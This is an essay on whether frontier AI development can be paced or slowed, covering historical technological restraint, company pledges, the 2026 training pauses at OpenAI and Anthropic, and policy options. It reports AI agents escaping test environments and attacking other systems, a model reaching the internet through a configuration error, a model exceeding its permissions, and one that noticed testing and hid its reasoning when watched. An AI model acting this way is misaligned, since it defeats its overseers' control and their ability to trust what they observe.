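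One of the three is nuclear power, where American safety rules have raised construction costs roughly tenfold. Another is vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. These might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month, but ethics boards have made such trials rare. AI Impacts argues that these boards have lopsided incentives, because people blame them for approving a trial that goes wrong but hardly ever for blocking one that would have saved lives. Its estimates of the lives that earlier vaccines could have saved are rough, with many thousands given in one place and between 100,000 and a million in another.

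The third case is spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. According to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), this could halt global warming for $1 billion to $10 billion a year, and by mid-century a large country could gain at least tens of billions of dollars a year from it. No country has tried it. Most climate scientists oppose the research, and campaigners have blocked even small experiments, so nobody can show that the method is safe. The attitudes of a fairly small group of scientists made a large difference, since the number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold within two years once the taboo on it weakened. But warming hasn't yet become very expensive, and governments may change their minds when it does.

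AI Impacts says the biggest weakness in its evidence is that the people who could have used these technologies might not have received much of the benefit. A company that had its vaccine ready a month earlier, for example, wouldn't necessarily have sold more doses. Where most of the benefit would have gone to the public, the company had little reason to use the technology, so holding back took little restraint.

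### The cases we don't see, and the ones that haven't ended

Any such collection is a biased sample, but the bias runs in both directions. Suppose that societies considered 100 technologies, built 60 and dropped 40. If historians remember 90% of the ones built and 10% of the ones dropped, the record will contain 54 that were built and 4 that were dropped. Restraint will seem to have happened 7% of the time instead of 40%. Maas thinks something like this makes us too pessimistic, because people remember new weapons more readily than cancelled ones. Those who do learn of a cancelled weapon may also assume that it could never have worked.

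Some abandoned technologies, though, could not have worked. Suppose people abandoned 40 of 100 technologies, and 20 of those 40 were useless. Then they held back only 20 of the 80 that would have worked, or 25%. A researcher looking for restraint can easily count a failed engineering project as a moral decision.

Pelopidas (2011) describes a similar bias in how experts think about nuclear weapons. Both optimists and pessimists tend to describe the number of nuclear-armed countries as rising gradually from zero in 1945 to nine, as if the rise were inevitable. That count leaves out South Africa, which gave up its six warheads, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which gave up the warheads they inherited from the Soviet Union. It also leaves out every country that considered building the bomb and decided against it.

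A sceptic can answer that a technology held back for a long time may only have been delayed, and we often can't tell from the evidence whether it has. If there were a 2% chance each year that someone would clone a human being, the first clone would take 50 years on average, and there would be a 56% chance of seeing none in the 29 years since 1997. So the absence of human clones so far fits a permanent ban about as well as it fits a ban that will probably fail this century.

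For a decision about AI, though, the length of a delay and how people use it matter more. The halt before Asilomar lasted only seven months, and scientists used it to agree on safer methods.

### How AI compares

AI meets some of the conditions that have helped restraint work. A handful of companies train the most capable models, so fewer organisations would have to agree than with genome editing, which any well-equipped laboratory can attempt. These companies also use enormous data centres, which are hard to hide. AI Impacts thinks lessons from nuclear power will apply better if powerful AI still needs large facilities and easily tracked equipment. It adds that outsiders may struggle to tell whether a data centre is training an AI model or updating a search engine. Inspectors would therefore have to check what the computers were doing as well as locate them.

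Once a model exists, it is much more like PGP. Anyone who has the file can copy it, and satellites can't detect the copying. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that regulators can prevent an innovation much more easily than they can stop the spread of something people already want and know how to make. The failures to contain machinery and encryption fit this well, since foreigners already knew what they wanted and roughly how it worked. CFCs are an exception, because companies had been making them for decades, but a CFC factory couldn't be copied by downloading it.

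The size and speed of the advantage make AI much harder to hold back. Many governments and investors expect the advantage to be very large, and companies don't have to wait for it. Maas observes in his Verfassungsblog essay that people have found it easier to drop technologies that needed long development and earned nothing along the way. A nuclear-powered aircraft is useless until it flies, whereas each generation of AI models brings in money that helps pay for the next. He also lists public dislike and control by a single institution as factors that made restraint easier in the past, and in 2022 he thought AI had little of either. Public worry has grown since then, but there is still no single institution that controls AI.

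Whether advanced AI has a substitute depends on what people want it for. For many purposes a narrower system would do, since a hospital that needs a program to read X-rays doesn't need one that can also run a company. A narrower system wouldn't be enough for a government that fears a rival's superintelligence. That government might instead accept good evidence that the rival wasn't building one either, or a share in the benefits of a system that several countries controlled, much as West Germany accepted American protection in place of its own nuclear weapons. No such arrangement exists for AI, but none existed for nuclear weapons in 1945 either.

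Partial restraint might also work less well for AI than for earlier technologies. As AI Impacts notes, the risks of most earlier technologies grew with the amount that people built, so someone who feared nuclear waste could think that halving the number of power stations halved the problem. The world has so far survived failures of restraint such as the spread of nuclear weapons to nine states, a secret Soviet germ weapons programme and He Jiankui's editing of human embryos. But if a single AI system could endanger everyone, an agreement that restrained nine developers out of ten would protect people only until the tenth built such a system.

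## Who sets the pace of frontier AI, and what have they done with that power?

An agreement covering every developer is easier to reach when there are few of them. Five American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI) train most of the world's most capable AI models, and several Chinese companies are some months behind. Their executives decide how much computing to devote to the next model, when to start training it and when to release it. Since 2023 they have left a good deal of evidence of how they use this power.

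Frontier AI developers only partly control the pace of development. They raise much of the money for training from investors, who can refuse. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to follow him to Microsoft, its largest investor, and he had his job back within five days. The directors had complained about Altman's candour, not about speed. Still, any director who has since considered slowing a company down will have seen that the board's legal authority was not enough to uphold its decision once staff and investors opposed it.

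Chip makers affect the pace of frontier AI because there are so few of them. Nvidia designs most of the processors that train AI, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that sells the machines that print the finest circuits. Governments can influence all three. The United States has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has loosened and tightened the rules several times. In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged Chinese companies from buying some of the Nvidia chips that the United States still allowed, partly to help Chinese chip makers. Both governments were seeking an advantage, but their decisions changed how much computing power Chinese developers could get, and therefore how fast they could advance.

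### The pause that nobody took

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if developers didn't act quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, but no major developer announced a pause and no government imposed one. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched xAI four months after it was published.

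Release dates alone can't prove that AI companies ignored the March 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, though people often cite the letter's failure as proof that nobody can stop. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in April 2023 that the company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, and no rival clearly overtook GPT-4 until early 2024. If every company had quietly paused, customers would have noticed very little. But Google announced in May 2023 that it was training its Gemini models, so we know that at least one company didn't pause.

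Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the proposal made little sense at the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says the question was always what anyone would do with the extra months. The models of 2023 were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so in his view researchers could have learned little from them about controlling systems that can. He is probably right about the laboratory work, but people could also have spent the six months working out how companies and governments might slow down together. In 2026, his own employees were among those complaining that nobody had done this.

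### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic had once made a stronger promise by itself, in its 2023 safety policy, to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its safety measures. It dropped that pledge in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

OpenAI had moved in the same direction ten months earlier. In April 2025 it gave itself permission to relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the decision publicly, and check that relaxing the safeguards didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm.

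These clauses follow the logic of the two-developer game, in which a company that expects its rival to race does better by racing too. If every developer had such a clause, a single reckless release could give all the others a reason to weaken their safeguards. Yet nobody forced either company to adopt its clause. Anthropic kept its pledge for more than two years while competing hard, then decided the pledge was no longer worth the risk.

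A conditional promise can also push the other way, if a company offers to stop once its rivals do. *Same Song, New Ticker*, an article in the sceptical technology newsletter Tech Trenches, says that Anthropic made such a slowdown pledge in June 2026, and dismisses it as a promise Anthropic would never have to keep, since at least one rival was sure to refuse. That may be true, but such an offer does some good even when it fails, because everyone can then see who refused.

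Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital investment for the year, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025. Much of this goes on AI data centres. A company that has committed to buying chips for years ahead needs revenue from new models to pay for them. Each round of investment the companies choose to make therefore constrains them further, by making it more expensive to slow down later.

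### What the employees asked for

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then happen too fast for anyone to understand or control the resulting systems. Governments, companies and the public might therefore need "the option to buy time". But every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and the signatories thought the world lacked the means to slow down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those means.

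This was a call for the ability to slow down, though some press reports described it as a call for a slowdown. The ability to slow down is a smaller request, and people with very different views of the danger could sign it. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Amodei.

A company in a prisoner's dilemma would want someone else to make slowing this research possible, even though its own leaders direct the work. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave another reason for signing the statement. He thought it would help establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. In a stag hunt, where each side slows down only if it expects the other to, that knowledge could change what people do even before any government responds. Schulman also wanted the companies to start designing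 ways to coordinate without waiting for the US government.

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote beside his signature that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally. Within weeks, OpenAI had paused some of its training, though for much less time than Gao had in mind.

### What the companies stopped

In mid-July, OpenAI agents under test left their confined environment and attacked another company's systems. In early August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, its next major model, might reach the "critical" level for hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. For two weeks, the company paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success, on the latest models it intended to release. It also postponed its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tried smaller ones, and started that run on 28 August. Altman said that the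 whole field would have to agree on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* (2026).

The September pause was broader and shorter. On 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its frontier models and stopped running them internally. It then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments, and they succeeded by using previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed these and resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* (2026). In a separate review, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems. They said in October that they hadn't verified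 the company's repairs, The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports.

In late September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model hadn't reliably stayed within its permissions.

Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. The company said on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused some riskier training for several weeks. By late October it had gone further and decided to delay pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. Amodei explained the delay a month later in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to the passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That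 Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), the delay is at least six weeks long, from November to January. Amodei says no incident prompted it, and that Anthropic wanted better protection against theft of the model and better alignment, meaning that the model acts as its developers intend.

| Company and date | What it stopped | Stated reason | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | An attack by its agents, and signs of dangerous hacking ability | Two weeks |
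| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Some riskier training, and outside hacking tests | Security and alignment, after break-ins during tests | Several weeks for the training |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | A model reached the internet | 11 days |
| OpenAI, September | October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model exceeded its permissions in tests | Release shelved |
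| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next model | Security and alignment, with no incident | At least six weeks |

These stops took computing power and staff. OpenAI's new system for spotting suspicious behaviour within 30 minutes requires 20% more computing power, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026). UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety, security and related work, and is moving more than a hundred other employees.

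But none of the stops halted all of a company's work. Anthropic continued smaller research projects during its delay, which Amodei acknowledges will make up some of the lost time. OpenAI was short of computing capacity that September. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the company had suspended new subscriptions to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to keep up with demand. A company short of capacity can use some of the chips freed from training to serve customers, so the pause may have hurt OpenAI less than it would have in a month with lower demand.

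Outsiders also have trouble checking these claims. The newsletter Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its preparations are good enough. The company disclosed the delay to investors in October, as a business risk, before presenting it to everyone else as responsible leadership. It also released new versions of its main models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. These criticisms are fair, but the prospectus is good evidence that the delay was real, as Tech Trenches accepts, because a company that lies to investors in a prospectus can face legal action.

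The stock market's reaction is another reason to doubt that companies have no choice. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced a six-week training delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an Associated Press report. Index funds had to buy the shares that day for unrelated reasons, so the rise doesn't show that investors approved of the delay, but the delay didn't cause a sell-off.

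### Amodei's three steps, and who answered

By September, at least two companies had shown that they could stop some of their work. On 9 September, Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, described one of the two, OpenAI, as wanting someone to slow the other companies too. On 11 September, Siddiqui reported that Altman had talked to his staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. Amodei published his first essay on 12 September.

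He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, the July attack had shown agents pursuing goals nobody had given them. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable but no better aligned group of agents could take over much of the internet.

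Amodei proposed that each company let outside evaluators work inside it with nearly the access of employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to letting evaluators in, whatever other companies did. Amodei stressed that pacing didn't mean halting, and thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

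*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and Musk wrote, "Dario is right." But Mark Zuckerberg suggested on 15 September that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. His position implies that a company can choose to hold back when it sees a reason to.

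President Trump rejected the idea of guardrails, saying that AI needed only a strong and smart president, and later said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". On 29 September he and the leaders of six technology companies nevertheless signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which no court can enforce. After Trump met President Xi Jinping that month, the two governments agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on regular talks. The Americans called these the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and the Chinese statement used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". These measures don't limit how fast anyone builds AI, though it would be hard to negotiate a limit without them.

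Amodei told particular people that AI development should go differently, and within three weeks most of them had answered, several with commitments that others can now hold them to. This counts against the claim that there is no one to address. The people who made commitments may not keep them. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that the evaluators haven't received the full access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, because the companies want to protect their trade secrets.

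In his November essay, Amodei asked Congress for a law that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Anthropic has begun a small version of this. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model in research on making future ones more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If a company finished such a model every eight weeks, a 14-day wait would let its researchers use the newest model for six weeks out of every eight. With a 60-day wait, they could never use the newest model, because its successor would arrive first. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, while Land's comparison with a hydrogen bomb includes no such control.

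Hours after that essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own statement, *People must remain in control of the future* (OpenAI, 2026). They want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but they also call it imperative to keep building smarter AI. The two companies therefore still disagree more about where to stop than about the direction.

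### The case against slowing down

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, thinks Amodei has solved the wrong problem. According to Freedom Bunker, he says Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He adds that when rules apply to companies with large legal teams, those companies write the rules and shut out newcomers. This is a serious worry about any regulator, but it is a weaker objection to a waiting period for models that advance the frontier, because the companies already at the frontier would be the ones waiting. A challenger would face the rule only once it had caught up.

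Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, made a more technical case in "AI Pause Will Likely Backfire" (2023). She argued that people learn to make AI safe largely by working with advanced systems, so a pause would slow safety research as well. A pause that only some countries joined would shift development to places with weaker rules. Chips would also keep improving and accumulating during the pause, so capabilities could jump when it ended.

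The size of that jump depends on how long the pause lasts. If a company's computing capacity grew by 77% a year, the rate at which investment is planned to grow in 2026, a training run that began six weeks late could use about 7% more computing power. One that began two years late could use more than three times as much. Belrose's objection is therefore weak against delays like Anthropic's but strong against a long pause that doesn't restrict chip production. Amodei also turns her point about safety research into a reason for pacing. He argues that today's models are finally worth studying, and that researchers need time to study them before more dangerous ones arrive.

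The most common objection to slowing down is that China would take the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026) estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow closely. Followers can train on the leaders' outputs and copy methods that others have already paid to test. If American companies slow down, Chinese companies will have less to copy and may slow down too. The essay concludes that limits on American computing power would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Nobody has tried this, and the estimates would be too optimistic if Chinese developers responded by doing more original research.

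Other critics think Amodei asks for far too little. He still calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might reach powerful AI first. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) replies that making superintelligence safe with high confidence will take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is far shorter than that, so he thinks the slowdown probably needs an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious about an agreement. If none followed, he would resume as slowly as he could without losing to China.

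Lifland and Amodei agree on more than their tone suggests. Both believe that people can change the pace of frontier AI, and both think the length of the American lead limits what the United States can do alone. They differ mostly over how long it takes to make AI safe, a technical question that neither can settle yet.

### What the public wants

Since the question first came up, surveys have found majorities in favour of slowing AI development. In April 2023 YouGov asked more than 20,000 American adults about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, and 69% supported it. The research group Rethink Priorities asked about a pause in different words that month and found 51% in favour and 25% against. Wording clearly matters, but supporters outnumbered opponents by at least two to one in both surveys.

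In 2025, Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if this meant fewer rules. Respondents preferred keeping the rules by 80% to 9%. In a survey later that year by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for restrictions, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it.

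All four surveys came before the incidents of 2026, so they aren't just a reaction to frightening news. But they measure what people say they prefer, and respondents give nothing up by answering. Many who want slower development also pay for the newest chatbot. Public opinion can affect the pace only when it changes what legislators or companies do, and it may now be starting to. Lotz (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that calls for new restrictions were growing in Washington just before power there was due to change hands.

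### Does one company's stop slow everyone?

A company that stops work delays its own models, but how much it delays the field depends on its lead over its rivals. Suppose the leading company will finish a new model in 12 weeks and its closest rival will finish an equally good one in 20. If the leader stops for six weeks, it still finishes first, in week 18, and the new capability arrives six weeks late. If the leader stops for 12 weeks, the rival finishes first, in week 20, and the capability arrives only eight weeks late. If only the rival stops, the capability still arrives in week 12.

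In this example, one company can delay the frontier by no more than its own lead. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks would be about as much time as a leader could expect to gain for the world, or a little less. He presents the short gap as a reason to admire Anthropic's sacrifice, but it is also a reason to doubt that a much longer sacrifice by Anthropic alone would achieve much more.

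The example leaves out how the companies affect one another. Amodei concedes in his second essay that being ahead "also accelerates the field", since others try to catch the leader. If that is true, a leader that slows down should take some pressure off everyone else, and the field could be delayed by more than the length of its lead. But a rival might speed up to take the lead, and researchers who dislike waiting might take their knowledge to it. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's strategy of setting a good example while at the front of the field draws others into the races for both safety and superintelligence.

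We can't yet tell from the record of 2026 which effect is larger. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, but it must have done most of the work on them before Anthropic's delay began. Any effect of the delay on Google's decisions would show up in the models it trains next.

Short pauses haven't cancelled out the acceleration. WPXI reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At double the speed, a company that paused for six weeks would still make as much progress in a year as it used to make in 92 weeks.

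Public test results won't settle the question either. Suppose the best score on some test rises by one point a month, and individual models typically score two points above or below the trend. A six-week delay would lower the trend by a point and a half, which nobody could distinguish from ordinary variation after a single stop. Public scores also cover only the models that companies choose to release.

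Better evidence would come from inside the companies. If each one told an outside body its planned start dates for major training runs, we could see whether a pause at Anthropic changed those dates at Google or OpenAI. Weekly records of each company's computing use would show whether pausing a run left chips idle or freed them for other research. Regular tests of unreleased models would show whether a company was still making progress during its pause, and hiring records would show whether its researchers had left for a rival.

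Even complete records of this kind would show only what happens when one company stops and the others know they can continue. The July signatories wanted to know whether the leading developers could slow down together. By early December 2026, several of those developers had said they wanted to, but no two had announced an agreement to stop anything at the same time.

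## What follows for the governance and oversight of advanced AI?

Governments have to choose between trusting the developers who say they want to slow down together, forcing them to slow down, and preparing for a future in which nobody does. The right choice depends on which of the four claims about agentless development is true, because each would rule out different policies.

If nobody designs the course of technology, looking for a plan or writing one is useless. A ministry that scheduled which AI capabilities should appear in 2028 and 2029 would be guessing. But lawmakers don't need such a forecast to write rules. A law against drunk driving works even though nobody knows where each car is going, and a law can make anyone who trains a very large model test it for dangerous abilities, whatever those turn out to be. The claim that nobody designs the course of technology therefore barely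 weakens the case for regulation.

If the no-difference claim were true, one company's restraint would achieve almost nothing by itself, and a company that wanted to help would do better to support a law that bound everyone. The claim isn't quite true of the leading developers, because a leader that pauses can delay progress at the frontier by roughly the length of its lead. But it is close enough to true that coordination matters much more than any single company's restraint.

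If no joint control were possible, people could only adapt. Hospitals would secure their networks before attacks came, and governments would share out the gains and losses. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) summarises Amodei's proposals of June 2026, which include wage insurance and possibly a universal basic income. But a government that can tax AI companies heavily enough to pay everyone an income can also make AI less profitable to build. Anyone who recommends such payments and also holds that nobody can affect what gets built has to explain why the tax wouldn't affect it. Adaptation is worth paying for even if joint control is possible, because attempts at control may fail.

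Even if no one were in charge of AI development, legislators could make someone answerable for it. Maritime law, for example, makes a ship's master answerable for the ship's safety. California's and New York's AI laws similarly place duties on "large frontier developers", a category that neither state's law contained before 2025.

### Making it less profitable to race

A frontier model needs tens of thousands of specialised chips, which come from a few suppliers, so a government can limit what developers can do without changing what they want. Rodriguez (2026) describes a slowly rising cap on the computing power that any company may use to train a single model. She points out that researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power.

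Suppose that each year developers would otherwise quadruple their computing, and better methods make each unit three times as useful. Without a ceiling on computing, effective computing grows 144-fold in two years. With a fixed ceiling, it grows ninefold in that time and takes about four and a half years to grow 144-fold. So the ceiling slows progress by more than half but doesn't stop it. To hold effective computing constant, a regulator would have to lower the ceiling by two-thirds every year.

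American export controls use the same chokepoint to keep China behind, but the government has had trouble making them work. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Chinese developers could rent restricted chips through data centres abroad until the Commerce Department issued a rule on 16 November to address this. By May, the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. These controls resemble Britain's old bans on exporting machinery, because the United States wants to keep using what it denies to others. A ceiling on everyone's training runs would be a different kind of policy, and no government has tried it.

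Licensing would let companies build what they liked until a model reached some dangerous level of ability, and then require them to prove that they could control it before making it more powerful. A company would gain little by reaching this checkpoint early if it couldn't pass. Rodriguez likes that the delay would last only as long as the problem, but she thinks today's safety tests are too weak to rely on. OpenAI's Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading. Hackers could also steal a model held at the checkpoint, since it would already exist.

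Liability makes companies pay for harm afterwards. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the July attack on Hugging Face one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Such suits can deter a company only up to the value of what it owns. If a release would earn an extra $2 billion but had a 1% chance of doing $500 billion of damage, the expected damage would be $5 billion, and a company that had to pay for all of it would wait. But a company worth $100 billion can't lose more than that, so its expected liability would be $1 billion and the release would still be profitable. Compulsory insurance would narrow this gap and give insurers a reason to inspect developers, though it wouldn't help with a disaster that left nobody to sue.

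### The law at the end of 2026

| Law | In force | Main duties | What officials or auditors can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Document models; for the most powerful, also test them, reduce risks and report serious incidents | Demand information, fine up to 3% of worldwide turnover, order a model off the European market |
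| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents | Fine up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Fine up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Undergo an independent audit every year | Check whether the company complied |

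The European rules presume that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The European Commission has the strongest powers in the table, but these mainly concern models that companies put on the European market, so they may not apply to a model that a company uses only inside its Californian offices.

The American state laws rely on disclosure, and Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* lists when they take effect. A company with yearly revenue of $40 billion takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes, so a $1 million fine can't outweigh the gain from releasing a model sooner. The companies' reports may matter more, because customers, insurers and courts can use them.

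Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by early December 2026, and lawmakers and lobbyists were still arguing over whether a federal law should override state laws (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, covers models above 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if this "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Other bills the law firm lists would require developers to be able to shut down their systems, or would pause advanced AI until the government had set up an agency to oversee it. Lau and colleagues add that Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER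 Act's sponsors, is rewriting it to require audits of recursive self-improvement.

The federal government has held back models even without such a law. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These episodes are strong evidence that a government can stop a frontier developer. But they are a poor model for oversight, because companies can't obey unwritten standards, and Fortune found few rules and little transparency behind the government's actions.

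### Why the companies can't simply agree

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids American competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, and a promise to delay better products looks a lot like such an agreement. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a pact to restrict output or slow innovation. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which softens the penalties for some joint research, would only partly protect a pacing agreement. Within eight days of Amodei's September essay, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), accusing them of agreeing to slow AI. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs based their complaint on the companies' public statements.

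Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, called the request "moat-digging" and suspects that established companies want protection from newcomers. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it a ruse. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, says that competition law doesn't prohibit genuine collaboration on safety, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

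Kanter is probably right about only some collaboration. Companies that warn each other about a new way to break into a model are sharing technical information, and in 2014 the authorities said that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. But if companies promise each other not to train a larger model before June, they are agreeing on what they will produce, and Mondaq notes that the 2014 statement doesn't necessarily settle whether they may do so. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, looks for ways that American policy could allow safety agreements without giving up its core principles.

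Legislators could avoid most of the antitrust problem by requiring pauses themselves. *Coordinated Pausing* describes a scheme in which developers pause when tests reveal dangerous capabilities. They might do so separately under public pressure, by agreement with one another, on the verdict of a shared auditor, or because a law requires it. An agreement could violate competition law, and using a shared auditor might too, but companies that pause to obey an act of Congress aren't colluding. The antitrust problem is therefore a good reason to legislate, but it does little to show that pacing is impossible.

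### Checking a promise between states

No legislature can bind both the United States and China, so each would have to be able to check that the other was keeping to any shared limit. Inspectors can't learn what a data centre's chips have been used for just by finding the data centre, so in 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. Inspectors could then examine a sample of chips and compare the snapshots with what the owner had declared.

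If a country secretly uses 10% of its chips for a forbidden training run and inspectors examine 50 chips at random, the chance that they miss the run is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If the run uses only 1% of the chips, the chance of missing it rises to 61%, and inspectors would have to examine about 300 chips to bring it down to 5%. A treaty can work without inspectors catching every violation, as long as they catch violations often enough and early enough that countries have more to lose than to gain by cheating.

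These figures assume that inspectors have a complete list of chips, but chips in a hidden data centre would be missing from it. Governments could keep a complete list by recording each chip as it left the factory, since there are few factories. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia has begun to require some overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips are. It did so because of export controls, but treaty inspectors could use the same method. Old chips and more efficient training would make inspection harder each year, so it is likely to work better if states agree on it soon.

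### Outsiders inside the companies

Inspectors of any kind have to see more than the finished product. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem behind the July attack arose much earlier in development, and that tests of the final model couldn't have caught it. Government supervisors already work alongside bank staff, which Amodei cites as a precedent for embedding evaluators in AI companies. Evaluators also matter for coordination, because a developer's offer to pause if its rivals do so "in a verifiable manner", which Lawfare quotes, means little until someone can verify that the rivals have paused.

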